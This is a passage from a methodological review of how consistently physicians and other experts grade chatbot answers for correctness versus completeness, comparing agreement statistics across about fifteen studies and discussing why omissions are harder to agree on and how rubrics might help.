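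No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency in each physician's own grading. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Based on that study, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the remaining disagreement in HealthBench, but biopsies may be a poor guide to AI answers. Having some of the physicians grade the same cases again later would measure their inconsistency directly.

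## Do experts agree less about completeness than about correctness?

In the fifteen studies that measured agreement on each dimension separately, experts did not generally agree less about completeness than about correctness. Agreement on completeness was lower by more than 0.05 in two studies, higher by more than 0.05 in seven, and within 0.05 of agreement on correctness in six. Most of the differences are small enough to be chance. Researchers who find low agreement about completeness often explain it by saying that facts are objective, while completeness is partly a matter of opinion, but these studies do not show the pattern we would expect if that held generally.

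In all fifteen studies, the same raters graded both dimensions, so differences between panels do not distort the comparison.

### Fifteen side-by-side comparisons

Several studies used only two raters. In *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions* (Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), two clinical pharmacists graded 220 answers about oral anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Three chatbots supplied 55 answers each, and a pharmacist and a cardiologist prepared the other 55. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two specialists rated 180 chatbot answers about sexually transmitted infections. In *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers checked 100 answers against official British public health guidance. In *The assessment of ChatGPT‐4's performance compared to expert's consensus*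 (2025), two examiners graded 17 answers about chronic ankle instability.

Three surgeons graded 25 answers about shoulder problems in *ChatGPT provides acceptable responses to patient questions regarding common shoulder pathology* (Ghilzai, Fiedler and colleagues, 2024). Three other surgeons graded 27 answers about infected hip and knee replacements in *Are ChatGPT's Free-Text Responses on Periprosthetic Joint Infections* (Draschl, Hauer and colleagues, 2023). *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026) also used three raters, for answers about recovery from lower back surgery.

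Some panels were larger. *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness and Safety of ChatGPT-4o Responses on Pressure Injuries* (Soddu, De Vito and colleagues, 2025) had five specialists grade 60 answers about bedsores in infants. Six experts took part in *Comparative Performance of AI Models and Clinicians in Evidence-Based Cardiovascular Disease Management* (2026), on heart disease in people with HIV. *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* (Vossen, Baraliakos and Polyzou, 2026) had ten rheumatologists grade 216 answers about pregnancy and family planning for women with rheumatic diseases. *A Comparison of a Customized Peripheral Artery Disease (PAD)-Specific Generative AI Chatbot* (2026) covers narrowed arteries in the legs.

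Haider and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* and *From Judgments to Issues* also report agreement on correctness and completeness separately. The table starts with the studies in which agreement on completeness was lowest relative to agreement on correctness. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Raters | Measure | Correctness | Completeness |
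|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The assessment of ChatGPT‐4's performance compared to expert's consensus* | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Khan and colleagues, ChatGPT-4.5 | 2 | Linear-weighted kappa | 0.50 (0.22–0.80) | 0.31 (0.12–0.51) |
| Same study, Gemini Pro 2.5 | 2 | Linear-weighted kappa | 0.80 (0.60–0.93) | 0.74 (0.54–0.90) |
| Same study, DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | Linear-weighted kappa | 0.68 (0.48–0.87) | 0.64 (0.41–0.88) |
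| Same study, answers by experts | 2 | Linear-weighted kappa | 0.76 (0.59–0.88) | 0.84 (0.64–1.00) |
| Draschl and colleagues | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.88 (0.72–1.04) | 0.85 (0.70–1.00) |
| Shi and colleagues | 6 | Average-rater ICC | 0.55 (0.24–0.76) | 0.52 (0.19–0.74) |
| *Comparative Performance of AI Models and Clinicians in Evidence-Based Cardiovascular Disease Management* | 6 | Single-rater ICC | 0.755 (0.712–0.794) | 0.754 (0.711–0.793) |
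| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.79 (0.62–0.92) | 0.79 (0.71–0.85) |
| *From Judgments to Issues* | 2 | AC2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Soddu and colleagues | 5 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, without AI support | 4 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.62 (0.53–0.69) | 0.66 (0.53–0.72) |
| Same study, with AI support | 4 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.60 (0.52–0.66) | 0.71 (0.64–0.76) |
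| Haider and colleagues | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Vossen and colleagues, mean of four chatbots | 10 | Average-rater ICC | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* | 3 | Single-rater ICC | 0.25 (0.12–0.39) | 0.32 (0.20–0.46) |
| *A Comparison of a Customized Peripheral Artery Disease (PAD)-Specific Generative AI Chatbot* | Several | Kappa | −0.01 | 0.21 |
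| Ghilzai and colleagues | 3 | Average-rater ICC | 0.48 (0.05–0.74) | 0.77 (0.47–0.90) |
| Feldman and colleagues | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.46 (0.27–0.65) | 0.76 (0.58–0.89) |

Agreement varies much more between studies than between the two dimensions. The surgeons who graded answers about joint infections agreed very well on both dimensions, while the raters of the lumbar fusion answers agreed poorly on both. Shi and colleagues' six surgeons also agreed poorly, although they worked from the same list of key points. Their average-rater ICCs are moderate (0.55 for accuracy), but the ICC for a single surgeon's grades is only 0.17 for accuracy, calculated as 0.55 ÷ (6 − 5 × 0.55), and 0.15 for completeness.

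Some high values also need caution. The surgeons in the joint infection study co-wrote the paper, and the upper limit of 1.04 for their agreement on factual errors is impossible, since kappa cannot exceed 1. The five bedsore specialists knew ChatGPT had written the answers. Soddu and colleagues name Fleiss' kappa in their methods but Cohen's kappa in their results. The published figures are almost certainly Fleiss' kappa, since there were five raters.

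### The two studies with lower agreement on completeness

In the ankle study, kappa was 1.00 for accuracy and 0.77 for incompleteness. This looks like a large gap, but it probably comes from a single answer. The final verdict was that two of the 17 answers were incomplete. If one examiner marked those two and the other marked a third as well, they agreed on 16 answers, and kappa is:

- raw agreement: 16 ÷ 17 = 0.941
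- chance agreement: (2 × 3 + 15 × 14) ÷ 17² = 0.747
- kappa: (0.941 − 0.747) ÷ (1 − 0.747) = 0.77

Had the second examiner accepted that one answer, kappa would have been 1.00 for both dimensions.

Khan and colleagues provide better evidence that experts agree less about completeness. Their pharmacists rated accuracy and completeness on five-point scales, after practicing on sample answers. They agreed less on completeness than on accuracy for all three chatbots' answers, but the reverse was true for answers by experts. The average kappa across the four sources was 0.69 for accuracy and 0.63 for completeness.

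Most of this difference comes from ChatGPT's answers, which also received the highest and most uniform grades. After the pharmacists had resolved their disagreements, ChatGPT's completeness grades averaged 4.85 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The standard deviation was 0.42 for its accuracy grades and between 0.53 and 0.68 for the other three sources on both dimensions. The two lowest kappas therefore belong to the two sets of grades that varied least. Khan and colleagues mention this ceiling effect and add that most disagreements about ChatGPT were between neighboring grades.

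The pharmacists may also not have separated accuracy from completeness very well. For both DeepSeek's answers and the experts' answers, the mean settled grades for accuracy and completeness were the same for each of the five drugs. If raters formed one general opinion of each answer and entered it twice, their grades would be similar on both scales, and differences in kappa between the scales would have little to do with correctness or completeness. Kappa was slightly lower for completeness than for accuracy for one of these two sources and slightly higher for the other.

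### Ceiling effects

The two specialists in Zhang and colleagues' study had the same weighted kappa for accuracy and completeness, 0.79, but their raw agreement was higher for accuracy. They gave different grades to nine of the 180 answers for accuracy (95% agreement) and to 25 for completeness (86%).

Both results are correct. Every disagreement was one step on the scale, so the observed disagreement, in squared steps, was 9 ÷ 180 = 0.05 for accuracy and 25 ÷ 180 = 0.139 for completeness. A kappa of 0.79 means that observed disagreement was 21% of the disagreement expected by chance, which must therefore have been about 0.05 ÷ 0.21 = 0.24 for accuracy and 0.139 ÷ 0.21 = 0.66 for completeness. The specialists disagreed nearly three times as often about completeness as about accuracy, but their completeness grades also varied nearly three times as much, because most answers got top marks for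 accuracy.

The specialists therefore gave identical grades less often for completeness than for correctness, but their grades separated better answers from worse ones about equally well on both.

The study of leg arteries is a more extreme case, with a kappa of −0.006 for accuracy and 0.208 for comprehensiveness. Kappa may be higher for comprehensiveness because the chatbots differed more in it, and not because the experts had a clearer idea of completeness. The customized chatbot, VERA, gave much less comprehensive answers than ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The median accuracy grade, however, was "completely accurate" for most questions and chatbots, so the experts had few inaccurate answers to identify. Neither kappa is high enough to support conclusions about individual answers.

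### Unequal scales and different measures

Ghilzai and colleagues found that graders agreed more about completeness (ICC 0.769) than about accuracy (ICC 0.477), one of the largest gaps in that direction. They used the scales from the 2023 ChatGPT study, which have six grades for accuracy and three for completeness. A shorter scale tends to raise Fleiss' kappa but has less effect on an ICC.

The spread of the grades probably matters more. Mean accuracy for the five shoulder conditions ran from 5.1 to 5.8, or 14% of the scale's range. Mean completeness ran from 2.3 to 2.9, or 30% of its range. The surgeons may have agreed better on completeness partly because the answers differed more in completeness. The confidence intervals also overlap widely, from 0.47 to 0.74.

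Eight of the fifteen studies clearly used scales of equal length for correctness and completeness: Khan et al., Zhang et al., Feldman et al., Draschl et al., Soddu et al., Shi et al., Vossen et al., and *From Judgments to Issues*. Of these, only Feldman et al. found that agreement on the two differed by more than 0.1, after averaging over chatbots where a study reports several. Much of the apparent conflict in the literature therefore comes from studies that measured the two dimensions differently or do not make clear whether they did.

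Haider and colleagues had three physicians judge whether each answer from the postoperative assistant was correct and grade its completeness from 1 to 5. The alpha of 0.609 for correctness treats grades as unordered, while the alpha of 0.675 for completeness gives partial credit for close grades, so the two are not directly comparable. The confidence interval for kappa on correctness, from 0.18 to 0.86, easily includes the value for completeness.

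The two dimensions also overlapped in that study. A majority of the physicians rejected four answers as incorrect, and Haider and colleagues explain that these answers were incomplete or did not match the reference answer's scope. Some gave general advice but left out the warning signs a patient should watch for, and others covered only part of wound care. The "accuracy" verdicts were therefore partly about omissions, so the comparison cannot show how well experts agree about false statements.

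The choice of measure can even reverse the result for the same grades. Vossen and colleagues calculated both Fleiss' kappa and an ICC from the ten rheumatologists' grades:

| Chatbot | Kappa, accuracy | Kappa, completeness | ICC, accuracy | ICC, completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.504 | 0.692 |
| Grok | 0.007 | 0.059 | 0.659 | 0.687 |
| DeepSeek | −0.043 | −0.029 | 0.343 | 0.259 |
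| ChatGPT | −0.006 | 0.018 | 0.497 | 0.649 |

For Gemini, kappa is lower for completeness than for correctness, but the ICC is much higher. For DeepSeek, kappa is higher for completeness and the ICC is lower. All the kappas are so close to zero that their order means little.

The ICCs are much higher than the kappas because they measure the reliability of the mean grade from all ten rheumatologists and ignore constant differences in strictness. The equivalent ICCs for a single rheumatologist's grades are between 0.05 and 0.16 for accuracy and between 0.03 and 0.18 for completeness. The "completeness" scale also covered relevance, so an answer could lose points for including too much as well as too little.

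A third statistic in the paper, Kendall's W, confirms that differences in strictness were a problem. It measures how consistently a set of judges rank the same objects, and Vossen and colleagues interpret it as showing the best consensus for DeepSeek and ChatGPT. But their test has nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of rheumatologists, while a test of whether the rheumatologists ranked the 54 answers alike would have 53. The calculation evidently treated the answers as the judges and the rheumatologists as the objects. A high W then means that the same rheumatologists gave the higher grades on answer after answer, which indicates lasting differences in strictness rather than consensus.

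### What counts as correct?

Feldman and colleagues divided correctness into two criteria. An answer was faithful if it added no claims or advice beyond the official guidance, and factually consistent if the parts that related to the guidance were accurate. Kappa was 0.60 for faithfulness, 0.46 for factual consistency and 0.76 for completeness.

Factual consistency is closer than faithfulness to the usual meaning of correctness. The reviewers compared each answer with a single passage, so a true statement from another government document would count against faithfulness. Completeness has a higher kappa than both criteria, by 0.30 over one and 0.16 over the other.

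Skew probably doesn't explain why kappa was higher for completeness than for faithfulness. When Feldman and colleagues used an AI judge to grade the full set of answers, medium and large models met the criterion for completeness about 90% of the time and the one for faithfulness only about half to two-thirds of the time. If the 100 answers that people graded had similar proportions, skew would have lowered kappa for completeness more than for faithfulness.

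However, the single passage gave the reviewers an unusually clear standard for completeness. An answer had to include the key points from it needed to address the question, and the reviewers also had a reference answer. Surgeons who judge from experience whether a patient has been told enough have a less clear standard, so these results may not apply to them.

### A study with impossible kappas

*Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction* (Tabrisi, Zdolsek and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the claim more strongly than any study in the table. Eight plastic surgeons graded three chatbots' answers to 40 questions about rebuilding a breast with tissue from the abdomen. The published kappa is 0.963 for accuracy but about −0.13 for informativeness. The researchers conclude that experts judge correctness consistently and differ on more subjective qualities.

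The same analysis gives a kappa of −73.428 for the raters' choice of the most correct and easiest to understand answer, −22.342 for the answer that belonged in a patient brochure, and −6.125 for the least helpful or potentially problematic answer. These values are impossible, because Cohen's kappa cannot fall below −1 and Fleiss' kappa for eight raters cannot fall below −1/7, or about −0.14. The values −0.453 and −0.199 are also too low for Fleiss' kappa.

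The paper names Cohen's kappa but does not explain how the researchers extended it from two raters to eight. An average-rater ICC has no lower limit, so the software may have calculated one and mislabelled it. In any case, the figure of 0.963 comes from the same analysis as the impossible values, so readers have no reason to trust it more, and discarding the impossible values would not make the two plausible-looking ones reliable.

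The study would be a weak test of the claim even if its calculations were correct, because it measured informativeness rather than completeness. An answer can give a lot of useful information and still omit the risk a patient most needs to know about.

### How certain are the differences?

Many studies publish separate confidence intervals for agreement on correctness and on completeness, and these intervals usually overlap. Overlap does not prove that the two values are the same. Separate intervals allow only a rough estimate of how precisely a study measured the difference between the two values. The figures below assume that the errors in those values are independent.

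| Study | Completeness minus correctness | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, ChatGPT-4.5 | −0.19 | −0.54 to 0.16 |
| *Comparative Performance of AI Models and Clinicians in Evidence-Based Cardiovascular Disease Management* | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, with AI support | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Feldman and colleagues, against factual consistency | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
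| Same study, against faithfulness | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.38 |

Khan and colleagues' result for ChatGPT is compatible with a very large gap or with none. The study of heart disease and HIV is far more precise and suggests that any gap is small, at least for its own experts and answers. Only two intervals exclude zero, and in both cases agreement was better on completeness. This is weak evidence that experts agree more about completeness, contrary to the usual claim, because the fifteen studies contain about twenty comparisons and about one interval would exclude zero by chance alone.

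The Nigerian result is also less clear than its interval suggests. Health workers wrote the answers with or without help from a language model, and the same four clinicians graded both kinds. For answers written without help, the difference in agreement was only 0.04. If completeness were easier to agree on in general, the difference should have been similar for both kinds of answer.

Experts agreed more about completeness than about correctness in eight of the fifteen studies, less in five and equally in two. These counts include even the smallest differences and use the average where a study has several results. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

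Researchers could test the difference in agreement properly with a paired bootstrap, in which each resampled answer keeps its grades for both correctness and completeness. Draschl and colleagues list their three surgeons' evaluations for each question in an appendix, so others could try this with their data, although the confidence interval would be wide with only 27 answers.

### Missing comparisons

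Only some of the studies that grade both dimensions publish separate agreement figures. *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology* (2024) reports accuracy, completeness and tone for answers by urologists and chatbots, but calculates weighted kappa across all the scores. A pooled figure cannot show which dimension caused more disagreement, and it can also overstate agreement. The median grade for chatbots was 5 for accuracy and 3 for completeness. If the calculation mixed these grades, raters could get a high kappa merely by giving higher numbers for accuracy, which they are likely to do because its scale is longer.

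Other studies grade completeness for only some answers. In *Evaluating COPD care assistance* (2026), about a chronic lung disease, physicians graded an answer's comprehensiveness only if a majority had already rated its accuracy as "good". *Evaluating the performance of large language models in sarcopenia-related patient queries* (2026), about age-related muscle loss, used the same rule, and the 2023 ChatGPT study used a less strict version.

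Such rules make sense for assessing a chatbot, but they distort comparisons of agreement between the two dimensions. The physicians graded both good and bad answers for accuracy, but only the better ones for completeness. If inaccurate answers also tend to be incomplete, the rule removes many of the clearest cases of incompleteness. Kappa for completeness could then be lower even if the physicians were equally good at judging both.

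Selective reporting could bias the published evidence in either direction. Researchers may leave out a low kappa for completeness because it makes their grades look unreliable, or report it because it fits the belief that completeness is subjective. No meta-analysis appears to have combined the comparisons. Averaging the published coefficients would not work, because the studies use kappas, alphas, ICCs and AC2, which measure agreement in different ways. A useful meta-analysis would need the individual grades, which few studies release.

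The existing comparisons also come almost entirely from medicine. The only exception is *From Judgments to Issues*, in which two annotators graded summaries of legal issues from court judgments. They gave identical grades to 24 of 28 summaries on correctness and the same number on completeness. Their grades were within one point of each other on 27 summaries for correctness and 26 for completeness. Almost all the grades were high, so the study doesn't show whether lawyers would agree equally well about a summary that omitted a decisive argument.

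## Why can completeness be harder to agree on?

An expert grades correctness by comparing an answer with the facts, but grades completeness by comparing it with a list of what it should say, usually one in the expert's head. Experts who know the same facts can still have different lists. If this explanation is right, agreement on completeness will be lower only where experts' lists differ more than their views of the facts. That is consistent with the fifteen earlier comparisons, which showed no general gap.

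Bologna and colleagues reprint a doctor's answer to a patient who asked whether the acne drug Accutane (isotretinoin) is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby. The doctor wrote that Accutane is not an antibiotic, that it can cause severe birth defects, and that patients should use two forms of birth control throughout treatment. Every physician who grades this answer for correctness checks those same statements. But the answer doesn't mention that patients must also avoid pregnancy for a month after the last dose, and physicians grading it for completeness have to remember that advice themselves to notice that it's missing.

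The same problem arises in research on AI summaries of medical records. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) explain that omissions are harder to detect than invented statements because there is no fixed set of claims to verify. *DocLens* (2023) similarly argues that a checker can't compare an omission with the source, as it would an invented statement, because the omission doesn't appear in the output.

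Experts can disagree about completeness for at least four reasons, shown here for the missing advice about Accutane.

| Source of disagreement | How two experts could differ |
|---|---|
| Which points belong on the list | Only one thinks the answer needs to cover the month after treatment. |
| How important each point is | Both expect the advice, but one calls its absence minor and the other calls it serious. |
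| Who the reader is | One imagines a patient who is merely curious about the drug, the other a patient who is about to stop taking it. |
| Whether the rater notices an absence | Both consider the advice essential, but one doesn't notice that it is missing. |

### Three experts with different lists

Suppose three experts agree on every fact about a topic but require different points in an answer. Expert A requires points 1 and 2, expert B requires points 1 to 3, and expert C requires points 1 to 4. They grade four answers as complete or incomplete.

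| Points the answer covers | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | 1 |
| 1–2 | Complete | Incomplete | Incomplete | 1/3 |
| 1–3 | Complete | Complete | Incomplete | 1/3 |
| 1–4 | Complete | Complete | Complete | 1 |

Raw agreement is (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.67. Half of the 12 verdicts are "complete", so chance agreement is 0.5, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.67 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.33. If the experts all used any one of the three lists, they would agree on every answer and kappa would be 1, even if they knew no more and read no more carefully than before.

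These experts differ only in how much they require, so they rank the answers identically. Experts can also require different points. Suppose that all three require point 1, but A also requires point 2, B point 3 and C point 4. One answer covers only point 1, and the other three each add one of the other points. The experts are equally strict because each accepts exactly one answer, but no two accept the same one. Raw agreement is 0.5, chance agreement is 0.625 and kappa is −0.33. Checking only for unusually strict or lenient raters would not reveal these differences. Physicians could disagree often in this way while being about equally strict overall, as they were in the HealthBench data.

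Small disagreements about individual points also add up when experts give a single verdict on a whole answer. Suppose an answer leaves out five points, each of which one expert in ten would require. Two experts would disagree about any one point only 18% of the time. But if each requirement is independent of the others, only 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59% of experts would find nothing missing, so two experts would disagree about the whole answer 48% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to correctness when an answer contains several doubtful statements.

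### Physicians' agreement on correctness and risks

Bologna and colleagues compared how well physicians agreed on the content of answers with how well they agreed on whether the answers warned enough about risks. They hired six physicians through a freelance platform and collected 300 answers to 100 questions from patients. Doctors wrote 100 of the answers, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both since superseded, wrote the rest. Three physicians graded each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks, once as a whole and once sentence by sentence.

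The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa. The last column has two values because they calculated kappa in two ways for the sentence grades.

| Dimension | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Grading single sentences improved agreement on correctness, probably because a physician can usually check one claim at a time. It helped less with risks, because a missing warning has no sentence to grade. Bologna and colleagues suggest that agreement may be low because it is hard to work out what an answer should have said.

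Communicating risks is only a proxy for completeness. An answer could list every danger of a drug and still leave out how to take it. The instructions also asked whether the answer explained risks in clear language, which is separate from completeness, and whether it detailed "all potential consequences". Hardly any short answer could meet that last standard if physicians took it literally.

The results for relevance fit the hidden-list explanation well. A relevant answer had to address all the concerns in the patient's question, so relevance also covers a kind of completeness. Yet physicians agreed on the relevance of whole answers almost as well as on their correctness. They could all see from the patient's question which concerns to look for, but each physician had to decide which risks an answer should mention.

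The gap in agreement between correctness and risks is probably smaller than it looks, because Randolph's kappa does not adjust for skewed verdicts and the physicians considered most answers correct. The average scores suggest that about 88% of verdicts on whole answers were favorable. If the rest were all "incorrect", a Randolph's kappa of 0.74 would correspond to a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.2.

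Individual physicians were also inconsistent. At the end of the study, each regraded six answers from the beginning. Their whole-answer grades matched the earlier ones 97% of the time for correctness but only 47% for risks. These figures are rough because they come from 36 pairs of grades per dimension. They suggest that a physician's idea of what an answer should include may change between readings, or that a physician may notice a missing warning once and overlook it another time.

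### Experts list different points

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a study in which three experts answered written questions about each of 24 research papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer. Their answers overlapped least when they had to name the most important features of a paper's methods or its limitations. The researchers read the answers and found that the experts had raised different points without contradicting one another. Together, the three answers were more comprehensive than any one of them.

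The experts in that study were assessing papers, not grading an AI's answers. But if each had graded an AI's answer for completeness against their own, an answer identical to one expert's could have seemed incomplete to the other two.

### The same gap under different grades

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) had five workers grade each answer to a question about a news article as complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing all information. The workers also explained what was missing and listed the sentences in the article that the answer should have used. The study is mainly of historical interest because its eight graders were trained crowdworkers, not experts, and most of the answers came from language models that are now obsolete.

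When the researchers merged the three lower grades into "not complete", Fleiss' kappa was 0.328. Workers called answers complete 67% of the time, so this kappa corresponds to a raw agreement of about 70%.

In some cases, the workers found the same gap but graded it differently. On a question about why inflation was expected to stay high, all five workers listed sentence 8 of the article, about housing demand and quotas, as missing. Four called the missing information major, but one called it minor. On another question, two workers listed sentences 17 and 18, among others, but one chose "major" and the other "minor". A third worker also chose "minor" but listed none of the sentences that those two had. The grades alone therefore don't show whether workers found the same gap.

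Some workers were also more lenient than others. One rated 69% of a set of GPT-3.5's answers as complete, while another rated only 43% of them as complete. Carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement, because an independent judge found 87% of a sample of 630 explanations plausible.

Wadhwa and colleagues then tried to correct for differences in how workers graded missing information. They gave GPT-4 the article, each worker's grade, explanation and list of missing sentences, and a rubric for how many points to deduct, such as 5 to 30 for minor details. GPT-4 returned a score from 0 to 100. Three expert annotators used the same rubric to score 145 of the workers' judgments. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by a mean of 8.1 points, compared with 10.1 points when the researchers assigned a fixed number to each grade. Without the rubric, GPT-4's scores differed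 by 12.9 points.

The method brought scores closer to the experts' but did not make the workers agree more. The average rank correlation between pairs of workers was 0.33 before rescaling and 0.32 afterwards. The correlation could change little because the researchers did not rescale "complete" and "missing all", which together made up 85% of the grades. They analyzed only completeness, so the study cannot show whether the workers would have agreed better on correctness.

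### How clinicians judge importance

Lin and colleagues' software, OmitEHR, searches a patient's hospital record for sentences that an AI-written summary may have wrongly left out. Two board-certified clinicians independently judged whether each of 250 such sentences, from 25 hospital stays, was a clinically meaningful omission. They agreed on 180 (72%), and Cohen's kappa was 0.43. For another 250 sentences, which a language model had selected, they agreed on 74%, but kappa was only 0.18, partly because both clinicians confirmed just 17 as meaningful omissions.

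When the clinicians rejected a sentence, they usually said either that it was clinically unimportant or that the summary already covered it. They disagreed on 70 of OmitEHR's 250 sentences. The published counts imply that in at least 46 of these 70 cases, the clinician who rejected the sentence called it unimportant. The clinicians therefore disagreed much more often about whether a sentence was important than about what the summary said.

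Even when both clinicians rejected a sentence, their reasons sometimes differed. They both rejected 109 of OmitEHR's sentences but gave matching reasons for only 68.

Importance also depends on the reader. A surgeon about to operate and a family doctor taking over a patient's care need different things from the same record. Lin and colleagues propose adapting their software to the reader's specialty and clinical question. Researchers could measure how much the reader matters by asking the same experts to grade the same answers for two different readers, but none of these studies did this.

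### Noticing what is missing

In the OmitEHR study, software had already found the possible omissions. An expert who grades a chatbot's answer usually has to find them alone.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how many omissions clinicians find. Three clinicians carried out 75 reviews of AI summaries of hospital records and doctor-patient conversations. With the source in front of them, they highlighted important content missing from the summary. Without help, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labeled beforehand. When software flagged likely omissions, their own highlights covered 60.3%, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without the software.

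If two experts each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a given omission, exactly one of them will notice it half the time, so they could disagree often even with identical lists. The true detection rate may be higher than 50.4%, because the clinicians may have seen some of the omissions that GPT-5 labeled and considered them unimportant. On the other hand, these clinicians could compare the summary with its source, which a physician grading a chatbot's answer from memory cannot do.

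*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which five general practitioners (GPs) looked for false statements and omissions in the same notes. The GPs listened to 57 mock consultations and reviewed five notes on each, four written by early language models and one by the doctor who held the consultation. They corrected every note and listed its errors. They agreed less on the number of omissions (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.374) than on the number of incorrect statements (0.541).

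The researchers also measured the word overlap between the GPs' lists of errors, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. It was 0.431 for incorrect statements and 0.268 for omissions. This comparison exaggerates the difference in agreement, because the GPs copied incorrect statements from the same note but had to describe omissions in their own words.

Moramarco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to human error and to differences in style, which were clearest for omissions. Some clinicians take thorough notes, while others record only the most important facts. On average, the GPs found almost four omissions even in the notes by the doctors who had held the consultations. Those doctors probably thought fewer facts were worth recording, since they are unlikely to have forgotten so much in about ten minutes.

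### What happens when experts share a source?

Experts may agree less on completeness than on correctness because each has an unstated list of what an answer should include. If so, the gap should shrink when they grade against a fixed source, which limits what could belong on the list. The comparison of chatbot answers with official British health guidance fits this prediction. Its reviewers worked from one short passage and agreed more on completeness than on correctness.

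Bedi and colleagues tested agreement sentence by sentence. Two clinicians independently labeled whether each sentence in 46 source documents was important and whether the AI summary covered it. An important sentence that the summary did not cover counted as an omission. The clinicians also labeled whether the source supported each summary sentence.

| Source | Cohen's kappa, omissions | Cohen's kappa, unsupported statements |
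|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Hospital records | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Radiology reports | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The gap is small for conversations and reversed for hospital records, as one would expect if a shared source helps experts agree on omissions. But the 0.42 is based on only 14 sentences that one or both clinicians called unsupported, and each clinician found only four omissions in the radiology reports.

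Bedi and colleagues' clinicians agreed closely on which source sentences were important, with kappas between 0.88 and 0.96. The OmitEHR study had disputes about importance, but its task was different. Lin and colleagues' clinicians saw only sentences that software had selected as likely omissions, while Bedi and colleagues' clinicians labeled every sentence, including many that were plainly unimportant. Bedi and colleagues also based their definition of importance on a human-written summary, which may have given both clinicians a common standard.

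Even with a fixed source, raters may agree less on completeness than on correctness. The GPs all heard the same recordings but agreed less on omissions than on false statements. They still had to judge which details from a recording belonged in the note. They also had to find each omission themselves, whereas Bedi and colleagues' clinicians considered every source sentence in turn. Checklists also ask raters about one point at a time.

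A shared list does not guarantee high agreement either. The chest surgeons in Shi and colleagues' study had one and still agreed poorly on both correctness and completeness. Even with a list, a surgeon has to decide whether a vague sentence covers a point and how much a missing point should lower a grade on a six-point scale.

### When experts dispute correctness

Experts can also disagree about correctness when they have a source to check. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts searched patient summaries for statements that a hospital record did not support. They agreed on an average of 1.55 out of 2.86 such statements per summary in 100 summaries written by doctors, and 0.67 out of 1.14 in 100 written by AI. Some of the disagreement may have come from oversight, because a reader can miss an unsupported statement as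 well as an omission.

Other disputes concern what counts as an error. In Moramarco and colleagues' study, the GPs marked several statements in one doctor's note as incorrect, but the lead clinician, who supervised the study, checked the note and found nothing wrong. The doctor had inferred medical conditions that the patient never mentioned. The GPs treated these inferences as errors because they were not in the recording, while the lead clinician accepted them as medical judgment. Whether this note was correct depended on an unwritten rule about inferences, and completeness often depends on a similarly unwritten list of what should be included.

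## Can a better rubric raise agreement about completeness?

A better rubric can probably raise agreement about completeness, mainly by giving all raters the same list of required points. The evidence is indirect, because none of the studies below graded the same answers first with a vague completeness item and then with an improved one. The studies still suggest which changes help and which leave much of the disagreement in place.

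### Naming the reader and the purpose

The easiest remedy is to state in a sentence at the top of the rubric who will read the answer and why. Raters who have the same reader in mind should expect the answer to cover similar points. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 2,500 Chinese medical test cases, of which 1,004 are labeled as written for lay people and 1,496 for professionals. Physicians fitted the grading criteria to the reader.

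Clinicians seem to want different things from the same document. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 Flemish clinicians judged AI summaries of 30 hospital discharge letters. Participants in an earlier workshop had written personal prompts for such summaries, but the study used one standard prompt for everyone. The 16 hospital specialists gave slightly lower overall grades than the 13 general practitioners, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). But overall grades can't show whether the two groups thought different information was missing.

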